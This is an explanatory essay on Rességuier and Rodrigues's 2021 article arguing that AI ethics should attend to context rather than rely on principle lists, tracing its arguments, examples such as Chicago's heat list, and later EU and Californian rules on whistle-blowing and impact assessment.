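# Ethics as attention to context: Anaïs Rességuier and Rowena Rodrigues on the ethics of AI

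## The "toothless" critique and the essay that followed it

In *Ethics as attention to context* (2021), Anaïs Rességuier and Rowena Rodrigues argue that work on the ethics of artificial intelligence relies too heavily on general principles, such as fairness or transparency, and should focus more on the particular circumstances in which people build and use AI systems. The essay appeared in Open Research Europe, the European Commission's open-access publishing platform, and continues an argument they had begun a year earlier in a short article. Both worked at the research company Trilateral Research at the time. Rességuier was a lead contributor to the practical tools for ethical AI produced by SIENNA, a European project on the ethics of new technologies, and Rodrigues was first author of the project's study of the legal and human rights requirements for AI and robotics.

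### Principle lists

In the second half of the 2010s, companies, governments and research institutes began to publish documents on what ethical AI should be like. A typical document lists and explains a handful of general values and is not legally binding. Rességuier and Rodrigues give three examples: the 2019 *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group, the recommendation on AI adopted in May 2019 by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, and Google's 2018 AI principles.

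The expert group's seven requirements are fairly typical of AI ethics guidelines. Rességuier, Brey and colleagues (2021) list them in *Multi-stakeholder Strategy and Practical Tools for Ethical AI and Robotics*, the SIENNA report in which the essay first appeared. People should stay in control of AI systems, and the systems should be safe and technically robust. Developers should protect privacy and handle data properly, be open about how a system works, treat people fairly and without discrimination, and consider the good of society and the environment. Somebody should also be accountable for the results. It is hard to object to any of these requirements, but it is also hard to know from the wording alone what a programmer should do to meet them.

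Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) surveyed the field and found 84 such documents, 88% of them from after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for more than a third, and no African or South American country had produced one independently of an international body. Transparency came up in 73, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and non-maleficence (avoiding harm) in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. Sustainability was in only 14 and solidarity in 6, which gives some support to Rességuier and Rodrigues's later complaint that AI ethics overlooks energy, raw materials and labour. But the expert group did include the environment on its list, so a set of principles need not leave it out.

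In its strategy paper, SIENNA found "remarkable convergence" among the main lists and saw no need to write another. Jobin and colleagues also saw agreement emerging on the five most common principles, but found that people meant different things by them. For instance, documents differed on whether transparency meant disclosing source code, how an organisation uses data, the limits of a system or who had invested in it. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations mainly proposed audits, while technical solutions came mostly from the private sector.

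New guidelines kept appearing nonetheless. AlgorithmWatch's inventory had 160 entries by April 2020, and Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023) reviewed 200 guidelines and recommendations in *Worldwide AI ethics*.

### The 2020 article

Rességuier and Rodrigues first criticised the "ethical principles" approach in *AI ethics should not remain toothless!* (2020), published in the journal *Big Data & Society*. They considered the approach largely ineffective and especially easy for industry to manipulate. Ethics itself "has powerful teeth", they wrote in the abstract, but the people working on AI were barely using them.

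A list of ethical principles resembles a statute because it is general and tells people what they should do, but no court or regulator enforces it. As part of their critique, Rességuier and Rodrigues describe this kind of AI ethics as a "softer version of the law", and they think companies favour it because it is softer. Legislation may strictly limit what a company can build, while principles leave it more discretion. A company that expects a statute can therefore offer principles instead, and legislators who accept them delay the statute. Using ethical commitments to avoid binding regulation in this way is called ethics washing.

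Wagner (2018) had already made the charge in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, which traced the term to a talk by Chris Marsden at a conference in Cambridge in May 2018 and said that ethics had become the new "industry self-regulation". One of Wagner's examples is a conference panel on which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. The speaker blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis, in which the company had been involved.

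Wagner's other main example is a public body, the European Commission, which had announced that it would develop ethics guidelines for AI based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner asked why it did not simply call for those rights to be implemented in digital technologies. When a right is turned into an ethical guideline, it becomes what Wagner called a "potential" right, and the person who held it has no legal recourse. The Commission had threatened stricter rules without specifying when it would introduce them, so companies would probably have to violate these potential rights often and openly before it acted.

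Wagner did not conclude that ethical commitments are worthless, and set out six minimum conditions for taking them seriously:

- early and regular participation by outsiders with a stake in the matter;
- independent external oversight;
- transparency about why decisions were taken;
- a stable list of standards, with a plausible justification for choosing those and not others;
- no use of ethics as a substitute for fundamental or human rights;
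- a clear statement of how the commitments relate to existing law, and of what happens when the two conflict.

The fourth condition is itself a list of principles, or close to one. So on Wagner's account, the problem with lists is mostly what surrounds them, and an organisation could fix that while keeping its list.

Ethics washing only partly explains why these documents exist. Companies and private-sector alliances issued 23 of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues found, so most cannot simply be corporate delaying tactics (though, as the Commission's case shows, a public body can also blur the line between a right and an aspiration). Taylor and Dencik (2020), in *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, drew on interviews with people in industry, activists and scholars, and found that firms vary considerably in how they use ethics. Rességuier and Rodrigues mostly write of a "risk" of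 ethics washing, which the evidence supports better than a claim about everyone's motives. They also avoid the opposite mistake of dismissing ethics altogether because companies abuse the word, which Bietti (2020) called "ethics bashing" in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*.

Rességuier and Rodrigues's other argument in 2020, which does not depend on bad faith, was that an ethics modelled on law does not help anyone think clearly about new situations. AI keeps putting people in situations that nobody had in mind when they wrote the rules, such as new uses of robots, new ways for governments and companies to monitor people, and new forms of dependence on technology. Rességuier and Rodrigues wanted an ethics that keeps renewing people's ability to see what is new, and they thought this required close work with social scientists. Pär Segerdahl, who edits the Ethics Blog at Uppsala University's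 Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics, agreed and considered this the more important part of their case. He added that philosophers would also have to question the framework of their own discipline.

General principles are meant to cover cases nobody foresaw, and "do no harm" applies even to harms that don't exist yet. But someone has to notice a harm before they can apply the principle, and a person who checks a new system against a list will tend to notice what is on the list. The complaint is therefore stronger as a claim about what people notice than as a claim about what the principles cover.

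### Anscombe's phrase

Rességuier and Rodrigues use Elizabeth Anscombe's phrase "law conception of ethics" for the view they are attacking. In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), Anscombe used it to mean the belief, held by Jews, Stoics and Christians, that divine law requires whatever a person needs to do to live virtuously. She argued that over the centuries of Christian dominance, words like "ought" and "obligation" took on a legal sense, as if every action were subject to a verdict. Philosophers later gave up the idea of a divine lawgiver but kept using the words. She compared this to a society that keeps using the notion "criminal" after it has abolished and forgotten its criminal law and courts. The word would still carry force but no longer make sense. She recommended dropping "morally wrong" and naming an act's specific fault, such as injustice or untruthfulness, as Aristotle had done.

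Anscombe also considered other legislators that might replace God, such as the norms of a society, the laws of nature or a kind of universal contract, and found none of them satisfactory. She was most dismissive of Kant's idea that people legislate for themselves, writing that "whatever you do 'for yourself' may be admirable; but is not legislating". Her objection applies well to a company's AI principles, which the company writes for itself.

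Rességuier and Rodrigues take from Anscombe the idea of commands that have lost, or never had, the institution that would give them force. Anscombe's problem is that "ought" stops making sense without a lawgiver. But they see that a company's promise of fairness still makes sense without a legislature or a court, and the problem is that nobody can hold the company to it.

Anscombe is also an awkward ally because she did not want to leave everything to the situation. Her main complaint about English moral philosophy was that it could no longer treat killing the innocent as forbidden whatever the consequences, and she held that getting someone punished for a crime they clearly did not commit is unjust in itself. She did accept that many ordinary cases, such as whether a late payment is unjust, depend on the people and the circumstances, and that one can teach this only by giving examples. That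 part of her paper fits much better with an ethics of attention to context.

Rességuier and Rodrigues also changed their terms slightly between drafts. In the SIENNA version, they describe AI ethics as dominated by a law conception. In the journal version, they put "a principled approach" first, meaning ethics done by stating general principles and applying them to cases, and offer the law conception as another name for it. The two can differ, because a designer might work from principles without copying the law, for example by weighing fairness as one consideration among several, with no thought of commands or verdicts.

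### SIENNA and the drafting of the essay

SIENNA, which the EU funded through its Horizon 2020 research programme, covered human genomics, human enhancement, and AI and robotics. It had to change its plans for AI because so many codes and guidelines came out in 2019 and 2020 that the people it consulted advised against adding another high-level document and recommended something more practical and detailed. The project responded with the report by Rességuier and colleagues, D5.4, delivered in February 2021. The report contains a general strategy and five further documents, including a method for building ethics into design and a set of research ethics guidelines. The last document, Annex 6, is the draft of *Ethics as attention to context*, with Rességuier as lead contributor and Rodrigues and Nicole Santiago as the other contributors.

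Rességuier and Rodrigues had already presented an earlier version of the argument, titled "Critical Insights from the Social Sciences and Humanities for the Ethics of AI", on 9 September 2020, during a two-day online SIENNA workshop. The participants included Anna Jobin, of the 2019 survey, and people from Google, Facebook, Microsoft, UNESCO, the engineers' association IEEE and the European Commission. Several of their remarks went into the essay. One participant said AI ethics should learn from what had happened in bioethics, and another raised the protection of whistle-blowers. A second workshop, on 26 and 27 October, brought in members of European research ethics committees, which review research projects for ethical problems. In their experience, each case needs somebody with the expertise to interpret the guidelines. In January 2021 SIENNA opened its drafts to public comment, and three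 named people responded to this one.

All this is decent evidence that people who work with AI guidelines found them too general to use. It is weaker evidence about what AI does to the people it affects, because the September participants came mostly from companies, universities, public institutions and professional or standards bodies. They included one consumer organisation but no group representing the low-paid workers who label data for AI systems, whose conditions the essay discusses.

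The report that contains Annex 6 opens with a strategy that takes the expert group's seven requirements as its starting point, so SIENNA published the criticism of principle lists within a programme based on one. This may partly explain the moderation of the essay, which proposes to "complement" the principled approach rather than replace it.

Open Research Europe publishes reviewers' verdicts and updates an article's status as they come in. The second version of *Ethics as attention to context*, from December 2021, has one approval and two approvals with reservations. According to F1000Research's *Open peer review*, a guide from the company that published the journal, a reviewer with reservations sees academic merit in an article but wants a number of small changes or significant revisions. Under the rules in the European Research Council's *Open Research Europe short introduction for ERC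 grantees* (2024), an article passes with either two full approvals or one full approval and two with reservations, so the essay passed. The first version, which Grandjean reviewed in *Referee report* (2021), had the same tally.

### What the essay adds

Rességuier and Rodrigues restate the 2020 critique in a single paragraph, then add the objection that abstract principles lose touch with the social, political and environmental facts behind AI, which the authors call "materialities". This objection does not depend on the earlier one. If every government passed strict AI laws, companies would have much less to gain from ethics washing, but the principles would be just as abstract.

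In 2020, Rességuier and Rodrigues called for an ethics that helps people see. In 2021, they looked for it in the ethics of care, a tradition that Carol Gilligan began in the 1980s and that starts from particular situations and relationships instead of impartial rules. They then made practical recommendations for six groups, from AI ethicists to science and engineering teachers. Under an ethics of attention, a company could still profess attentiveness as easily as it once professed fairness. Rather than rely on goodwill, they want policy-makers to require, or at least encourage, assessments of what AI systems do to people before, during and after deployment.

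## The argument for attention to context

### What a principle leaves out

A general principle covers many cases because its writers leave out the details in which those cases differ. Rességuier and Rodrigues base their argument on this. They call the neglect of context one of the "constitutive features" of the principled approach, so a better-drafted list of principles would also neglect context.

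They take this criticism from the ethics of care. Gilligan, who studied moral development, contrasted care with an ethics of justice, which looks for rules that hold for everyone. Care starts from how the people involved depend on one another and what they need. It is a way of reasoning that considers circumstances and vulnerabilities that a principle or a number would leave out. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin point out in *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* (2023) that this doesn't mean deciding by pity or altruism.

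Rességuier and Rodrigues take as their model of the justice approach the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment by the political philosopher John Rawls in which people choose principles without knowing their own race, gender, wealth or nationality. Nobody can favour their own side, so the principles should be impartial. Rességuier and Rodrigues connect this with what the philosopher Thomas Nagel called the "view from nowhere", a standpoint that belongs to no one in particular. They accept that the method has value, but it achieves impartiality by removing the facts an ethics of care would start from.

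Applying the same rule to everyone can still produce unfair results, as in university admissions. A university that wants to treat all applicants alike might convert their grades to a single scale. But in Spain, according to Villegas-Galaviz and Martin, only one student in twenty gets the highest grade, so the conversion puts a Spanish applicant at a disadvantage against someone from a country with more generous grading. Nobody could discover this by studying the rule, because the problem lies in how Spanish teachers grade.

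### The immaterial narrative

Rességuier and Rodrigues think abstraction does particular harm in AI because people already talk about the technology as if it had no physical existence, a habit they call the "immaterial narrative". Their main example is the word "cloud", which makes stored data sound weightless, although the data sits in giant data centres that consume a great deal of energy. Training AI systems also takes energy and raw materials. In their draft for SIENNA, Rességuier and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler that maps the labour, data and natural resources behind one product, the Amazon Echo.

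The narrative also hides the micro-workers on platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk who prepare, label and check the data that go into AI systems. Rességuier and Rodrigues say these workers are extremely poorly paid and have no social security protection, and they accuse the industry of pretending that machines do all this work.

The two kinds of abstraction make each other worse. A developer who asks whether a system is fair will probably think of the people it makes decisions about. Fairness also covers the people who labelled the data, but the word does not bring them to mind, and a developer who believes the labelling was automatic has no reason to consider them. The argument is stronger for labour than for energy, since the expert group's seven requirements cover the environment but do not mention the people who prepare the data. The essay gives no figures for energy use or pay.

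Villegas-Galaviz and Martin add a psychological argument, drawing on the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman. They argue that people find it easier to harm those they neither see nor hear, and that AI increases this "moral distance". Their example is Amazon, which they say rates its delivery drivers by algorithm and fires them by email. A human manager might have driven the same routes, and would have to speak to a driver before firing them. They include principlism among the causes of moral distance, along with hierarchy and complex processes. But the Amazon case is mainly evidence about automation, since the distance would exist even if the company had no list of principles.

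### Gender Shades and the privilege hazard

Rességuier and Rodrigues are most concerned that AI will deepen existing inequalities, especially those of race and gender. Their main evidence is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru compared how accurately commercial programs classified the gender of faces from different groups. The programs worked best for white men and worst for black women, with white women and black men in between. Rességuier and Rodrigues attribute this to developers who took white men as the norm when they trained their systems.

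The study describes products that existed at the time. But Villegas-Galaviz and Martin observe that the problem continued after it was known, citing a Facebook system that labelled Black people as "primates" in 2021.

A single accuracy figure for all faces can hide a gap like this, because a program can do badly on a small group and still score well overall. Somebody has to think of splitting the results by group. *Gender Shades* is therefore a good example of what attention can find, but a weaker example of a failure of principles, because once people know about the gap, they can judge it unfair by any ordinary principle of fairness.

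Rességuier and Rodrigues adopt a harsher criticism from Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein's *Data Feminism* (2020), which argues that data ethics relies on "concepts that secure power" and so helps to keep the current distribution of power in place. D'Ignazio and Klein also describe a "privilege hazard", in which people with good educations and respected credentials are "poorly equipped to recognize instances of oppression in the world". Rességuier and Rodrigues see a parallel in the ethics of care, which criticises the "indifference" of people in power.

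This fits awkwardly with the earlier part of the argument. Rawls's veil hides which position a person will occupy, and someone who might turn out to be a micro-worker has good reason to care about how much micro-workers earn. So the veil is a poor model of indifference to the badly off. The people who write AI guidelines, however, know their own position. They come mostly from rich countries, and the stronger complaint is that they mistake their own perspective for a neutral one. Anyone who makes that mistake would benefit from doing more of Rawls's exercise, as well as from talking to the people affected.

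### Two policing programmes in Chicago

Rességuier and Rodrigues conclude that AI ethics should pay attention at two levels at least. The first is how a system is developed, including where its training data came from. The second is the setting in which people will use it, and for what purpose. Someone working with health data, for instance, should know that white men are heavily over-represented in it, which can lead to worse care for everyone else. They also recommend a proposal by Gebru and colleagues that the makers of a dataset should document why and how they collected it and what it is suitable for.

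Attention to a situation includes attention to power relations, from those inside a design team to the influence of large technology companies on regulation. Rességuier and Rodrigues quote the philosopher Sandra Laugier, who says that care puts "the reality of inequality before the idealness of principles".

One of their examples is a 2019 article by Peter Asaro on predictive policing, the use of past data to predict where crimes will happen or who will be involved in them. Asaro compares two programmes that tried to reduce gun violence among young people in Chicago.

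In 2012 the Chicago police began using an algorithm called the Strategic Subjects List, which officers knew as the "heat list". It gave people a score of up to 500 based on 48 factors, such as arrests, gang affiliation and having been a victim of violence, and also took into account whom they had been arrested with. The early version covered more than 398,000 people and rated 1,400 of them at high risk of being involved in violence. Of the roughly 258 people with the top score, only 48% had ever been arrested for a gun crime.

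A bare principle of fairness requires that such a system not discriminate. An auditor could check that race is not among the inputs and that the predictions are as accurate for black residents as for white ones. Suppose the list had passed both tests.

Attention to the system's development would still have turned up two problems. The first is the quality of the records. In 2019 the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, found that inaccurate or falsified records had gone into police data in several jurisdictions, including Chicago. An auditor who tests predictions against the same records will not notice these flaws. The second problem is that the list used one score, for being "involved in violence", for both likely victims and likely perpetrators. Such a score can be equally accurate for every racial group and still treat someone in danger as dangerous.

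At the level of use, many officers did not know how the list worked and assumed that everyone on it was a perpetrator. Police used the list to decide whom to watch more closely and whom to round up for questioning after a violent crime. Asaro reports that this had no effect on violence, either for the individuals on it or for the city.

The other programme, One Summer, offered young people jobs. In 2012 it took more than 700 applicants aged 14 to 21 from 13 schools in poor and violent neighbourhoods. They worked 25 hours a week for eight weeks at the minimum wage and attended training sessions. Participants had 51% fewer arrests for violence than a control group, a figure that later research revised to 43%. The programme used data mainly to choose the schools.

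Asaro notes that the city could in principle have used the heat list to recruit for the jobs programme. The same scores would then have led to help instead of police questioning. Someone auditing only the scores could not tell these two uses apart, and this is the example's best argument for looking at context.

The results show that summer jobs reduced arrests, but they are less informative about ethics. An official who had never heard of the ethics of care could have chosen the programme because it reduced arrests. Asaro acknowledges that the people behind the two projects were not necessarily influenced by the traditions the projects illustrate.

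A richer idea of fairness would also cover some of what the bare one misses. *A New Frontier of Policing* argues that predictive policing can be unfair even if it is unbiased, for example when it places unequal burdens on citizens. This is still a general principle, and it applies to the heat list, but to apply it someone has to find out who carries the burdens, which means asking what officers do with the list.

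### Guidance without instructions

Rességuier and Rodrigues raise an objection to their own view. If ethics is mainly attention to particular situations, any general recommendation seems to repeat the mistake they criticise, yet their essay ends with several pages of recommendations.

Rességuier and Rodrigues say their recommendations offer a different kind of guidance from principles, which tell people what to do. The recommendations are meant to enable people to work out the right thing to do from within their own situation. They call this ability "ethical agency" or "normative capacity", a term from the French philosopher Georges Canguilhem. A developer who has to decide whether to release a system might need time to assess its effects, a colleague who understands the people concerned, and protection if she objects. An organisation can provide all of these without knowing what she should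 decide.

Rességuier and Rodrigues are also responding to a complaint from someone at a large technology company, who told the SIENNA project that ethicists risk arriving on a "high horse" with fixed ideas of what engineers should do. They want ethicists to build on the moral sensitivity that developers already have. As evidence of that sensitivity, they cite a survey of British technology workers that Miller and Coldicutt reported in *People, Power and Technology* (2019) for the think tank Doteveryone.

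In Ipsos' *Technology Professionals Survey*, 1,010 people in digital, data and technology roles filled in an online questionnaire in February and March 2019. Ipsos did not balance the sample by role or demographics, so it may not represent the workforce. Of all respondents, 79% agreed that it is important to consider the potential consequences for people and society when designing new technologies. The essay's other figure, 81%, is the share of respondents working in AI who wanted more opportunities to assess the impact of their products, compared with 63% of all respondents. Miller and Coldicutt's report does not give the size of the AI group.

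Respondents' reports of what they had done are better evidence of moral sensitivity than their agreement that consequences are important, since agreeing takes no effort. Among all respondents, 28% had seen a decision at work that they thought could harm people or society, and among those in AI it was 59%. Of the people who had seen such a decision, only 10% did nothing about it, and 18% left the company as a result.

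Rességuier and Rodrigues say that Miller and Coldicutt call this sensitivity a "personal moral compass". But in the survey report, the phrase refers to one of the informal aids that workers rely on, along with talking to colleagues and searching the internet. Miller and Coldicutt think these aids are inadequate and call for "much clearer parameters". Of the respondents, 78% would have liked practical methods and resources. Government regulation was the most popular way of holding companies to their responsibilities, although respondents in AI preferred company policies. Only 2% chose a voluntary commitment. These findings support the essay's claim that moral sensitivity needs help, but they also show that workers wanted rules, which Rességuier and Rodrigues play down in their account of normative capacity.

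A more serious difficulty is that developers tend to have the education and credentials that, according to D'Ignazio and Klein, make people bad at recognising oppression. The survey measured whether developers care about harm, but they can care a great deal and still overlook it. If the privilege hazard is real, strengthening a developer's own judgement won't be enough. Rességuier and Rodrigues do want developers to work with social scientists and the communities their systems affect, so the capacity they describe probably has to belong to a group more than to any one engineer.

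### Complement or shift

Rességuier and Rodrigues want to "complement" the principled approach, but they also call for a shift of attention "away from high-level abstract principles" towards practice and context. Both phrases are already in the SIENNA draft, so revision for the journal did not introduce the difference between them.

Principles and attention to context are compatible if the shift concerns where people put their effort. There were already plenty of lists of principles and, in Rességuier and Rodrigues's view, far too little work on particular situations. One can keep the existing lists, stop writing new ones and spend the time finding out what a system does to people. Rességuier and Rodrigues support this reading when they write that principles can provide "the broad lines" but cannot fully dictate what to do in a specific case.

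Attention also needs principles, or at least values that work like them. A developer may discover that a dataset contains few women, or that the people who labelled it earned very little. To see either as wrong, she needs some idea of fairness or of what people owe workers. The essay's examples rely on such ideas throughout. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin, who also offer care as a complement to principles, explain more explicitly that some distance from the people affected helps a decision-maker apply common standards and avoid favouritism.

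Other passages are harder to reconcile with the view that attention to context complements principles. If the usual concepts of data ethics "secure power", then keeping them and adding attention to context would leave the harm in place. Rességuier and Rodrigues would have to say which concepts they mean and replace those. They also write that ethics is "primarily" about attention to specific situations, which makes principles subordinate.

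The difference would matter when the two approaches conflict. To find a gap like the one in *Gender Shades*, an auditor needs to know the skin colour and gender of the people in the data, but a company following a strict privacy principle might not record them. Rességuier and Rodrigues don't say what should take priority in such cases. Given their view of general rules, they would presumably leave the decision to people who know the particular system, just as a research ethics committee interprets its guidelines for each project.

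## The recommendations and what has come of them

### What the 48 recommendations ask for

Rességuier and Rodrigues end their essay with 48 recommendations: ten for AI ethicists, twelve for the AI industry, ten for researchers and developers, eight for policy-makers, five for public research funders and three for people who teach science and engineering. Many are repeated almost word for word across groups, so there are far fewer than 48 separate ideas.

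| What they ask for | Number | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Work with social scientists, or fund their research | 6 | Ethicists, industry, researchers and developers, funders |
| Engage with affected communities | 5 | Everyone except educators |
| Assess the impacts of AI | 4 | Industry, researchers and developers, policy-makers, funders |
| Set up research ethics in private companies | 4 | Industry, policy-makers |
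| Protect whistle-blowers and unions, or report harmful systems | 3 | Industry, policy-makers, researchers and developers |
| Make teams more diverse | 3 | Ethicists, industry, researchers and developers |
| Consider labour and the environment | 2 | Ethicists |
| Consider not building a system | 1 | Researchers and developers |
| Beware of hype, technological fixes, the privilege hazard and the idea that technology is neutral | 13 | All six groups |
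| Other requests, such as training developers and sharing case studies | 7 | Ethicists, industry, educators |

Hiring a social scientist is a concrete recommendation that follows from the essay's argument. The problems with Chicago's heat list lay largely in police records and in how officers used the scores, and a social scientist is more likely than an engineer to look there. The recommendation to "engage more with the impacted communities" is vaguer. Rességuier and Rodrigues don't say when to consult people or whether those people should be able to change a project, so a company could hold one public meeting and claim to have engaged.

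Impact assessment is also a concrete act. The assessments should cover ethical, social, environmental and human rights effects, and continue after deployment, because some harms, like the officers' misreading of the heat list, only appear once people use a system. But the essay does not specify who should carry them out, whether to publish them or what result should stop a project. It also tells policy-makers to "Require/encourage/mandate" assessments, so a government could easily choose only to encourage them.

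Rességuier and Rodrigues seem to address some of their requests to the wrong people. They ask only researchers and developers to consider not building a system when its problems are too severe and too hard to mitigate. A developer can refuse to work on a product, but usually only her employer can cancel it. They also ask only ethicists to consider the conditions of micro-workers, although these workers are one of the essay's main examples of what AI ethics overlooks. They don't ask companies to pay micro-workers more or governments to give them social security. Stronger unions might help these workers, if they could organise.

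Thirteen of the recommendations mainly concern attitude. One, addressed to five of the six groups, is to recognise that technology cannot solve every social problem, and nobody could check whether a company had done so. People told to "pay attention" to the privilege hazard would have to notice their own blind spot, so the same lists' advice to recruit different people and talk to those affected would probably help more.

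### Project Maven

Rességuier and Rodrigues want companies to provide a safe environment for whistle-blowers and union members, and they want policy-makers to create protections where none exist. They also ask developers to report harmful systems to regulators, civil society organisations or databases of AI incidents.

Their example is the Google employees who protested against Project Maven, in which the company was developing AI for the US military's drone programme. The employees objected to Google entering what they called "the business of war". Rességuier and Rodrigues argue that ethics involves asking hard questions and that people with the courage to ask them need protection from the consequences.

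The example fits the essay well because the employees objected to what the technology was for, which a developer could miss by looking only at the code. Their protest was also collective, which shows why unions belong in the recommendation alongside whistle-blowers. But a law that protects only people who report wrongdoing would not cover these employees, because they disagreed with their employer about what the company should do and were not exposing a crime or a hidden defect.

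### Norms and reflection

Nobody enforces these recommendations, just as nobody enforces the principles that Rességuier and Rodrigues criticised in 2020. A company that ignores all twelve recommendations for companies faces no consequences. Rességuier and Rodrigues describe their guidance as "not prescriptive or imperative", but they list what each group "should" do, and "conduct assessments" is an instruction.

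The objection is only partly fair, because no essay can enforce anything. But Rességuier and Rodrigues could have explained which of their recommendations need legal or institutional force and who should provide it.

Rességuier has since partly done this in *Power and inequalities* (2023), a handbook chapter that describes two relations between ethics and power. Ethics can work as soft law, which limits some people's power over others, or as a constantly renewed attention, which increases people's power to act. She wants institutions to put ethics into practice through procedures such as research ethics review, with mechanisms to ensure compliance.

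She explained the distinction further in a workshop talk that November, *The need for an interdisciplinary approach to AI research* (2023). Ethics consists of norms and an ongoing process of attention and reflection. Reflection produces and changes norms, which in turn give it structure. In her view, AI ethics has confused the two and so weakened both. Its norms are weak and easy to manipulate, which allows ethics washing. Its reflection is superficial, ignores context and does not question who holds power.

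She proposes strengthening each separately. In *Research ethics frameworks for artificial intelligence* (2024), a conference abstract, she gives the example of Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, which can withdraw money from projects that do not meet its ethics requirements. For the reflective side, she suggests that researchers submit a statement on how their project might affect society, or discuss the project with an expert at several stages. In her talk, she also called for review to continue throughout a project, in industry as well as universities, and to consider more than the research participants.

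This is a good answer for part of the 2021 list, because impact assessments, ethics committees and whistle-blower protection can all become norms with penalties. Wariness of hype and attention to privilege are matters of reflection, and enforcing them would make little sense. Rességuier has also become more favourable to rules. She and Rodrigues once objected to treating ethics as a softer version of the law, but she now describes research ethics approvingly as "soft law". The two positions are compatible because the soft law she now supports comes with a sanction.

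"Confusion" seems too generous a diagnosis. A company that publishes principles to delay legislation probably understands the difference between a norm and a reflection, and prefers a norm without penalties. Withdrawing funds also works only on people who need the funder's money, and large technology companies pay for their own research. In *AI research ethics is in its infancy* (2024), Rességuier and Fabienne Ufert propose that ethics committees draw on the EU's AI Act, which was then a draft.

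### Whistle-blower protection

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Article 87 extends the EU's Whistleblower Directive to people who report infringements of the Act. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the protection against retaliation covers reports made from 2 August 2026. The European Commission has also opened a channel for reporting to its AI Office, which should normally tell whistleblowers within three months what it has done. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* adds that people can follow their report and answer questions while staying anonymous.

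How well this works will depend partly on the country, because EU directives take effect through national laws. According to a 2024 Commission report cited by artificialintelligenceact.eu, several member states needed to improve their laws, including their measures against retaliation.

California passed its own law, Senate Bill No. 53 (2025), in September 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that it protects employees who tell regulators or their employer about violations of the law or about dangers to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk". Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) lists the duties on employers: an annual written notice of workers' rights, an anonymous internal channel, monthly updates to the person who made a report and regular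 summaries for the company's directors. These duties are much closer to the "safe environment" that Rességuier and Rodrigues wanted than a general promise not to retaliate.

However, the law covers only a narrow range of concerns. A catastrophic risk has to endanger 50 lives or threaten $1 billion in damage, according to Booth (2025), in *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers*. An engineer who discovers that a program works badly for black women, or that the people labelling its data earn almost nothing, has not found a catastrophic risk under this definition. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomes the law as a step forward but argues that its protection falls short.

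Neither law would do much to protect the Maven protesters, because both cover people who disclose particular kinds of information and generally not people who object to a project. Objecting to a company's involvement in war is not in itself a report of an infringement or a catastrophic risk. The AI Act also does not apply to systems designed exclusively for military purposes. Other employment laws might protect such workers.

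There is no evidence that the essay led to either law. The EU directive dates from 2019, two years before the essay, and Booth describes the Californian protections as a response to concerns from employees at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### Impact assessment after the 2026 delay

The AI Act applies many of its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems, including many used in education, employment, policing and public services. Article 27 requires some organisations to assess how these systems will affect fundamental rights before using them. Recital 96, in the Act's preamble, lists the organisations covered as public bodies, private providers of public services such as healthcare or housing, and certain other users such as banks and insurers. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, they must describe what they intend to use the system for, how often and over what period,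 and update the assessment when circumstances change.

This assessment would require some of the attention to use that Rességuier and Rodrigues call for. A European police force that wanted its own heat list, if the Act allowed one, would have to state in advance how it intended to use the scores. But the duty is narrower than their recommendation. It covers fundamental rights but not the environment, and it falls on the organisation that uses a system, not on the developer who knows where the training data came from. An ordinary private company that uses AI to screen job applicants would not have to carry one out.

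The duty also does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027 in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from August 2028. According to the regulation, the delay was needed because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up the responsible authorities. This is a reasonable argument for some delay, since an assessment that no authority is ready to check would be little better than a voluntary one.

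The exemption for older systems is harder to defend if ethics requires attention to context. If a system is already on the market when the rules start, they will apply to it only once someone significantly changes its design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A bank could therefore keep using an older credit-scoring program for years without assessing it. But a program's effects can change while its design stays the same, as they would have in Chicago if the city had used the heat list to offer people jobs.

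The 2026 regulation also addresses the conflict between privacy and the search for bias. Looking for bias can require data that EU law treats as especially sensitive, such as ethnic origin. The AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias in exceptional cases. The regulation extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to the providers and users of other AI systems. They may use the data only when it is strictly necessary and other data, such as anonymised data, would not work, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. This general rule settles the conflict in some detail, but it does not oblige these additional groups to look for bias.

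### Research ethics in private laboratories

The request for research ethics in private companies has received the least legal support of the three. Article 2(6) of the AI Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The European Commission confirms that the Act also does not cover research, development and prototyping before release. Under Recital 25, all research should follow recognised ethical and professional standards, but recitals do not create legal duties on their own, and this one does not mention ethics committees.

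Wernick and Meding (2025) argue in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* that the exemption is narrower than it looks. Researchers who upload a model to a public site may be placing it on the market, even if they charge nothing. A system built for a company's own use can count as "put into service". Real-world tests of high-risk systems have their own rules. It is also unclear how the exemptions apply to the research units of companies like Google and Meta, which do similar work to universities.

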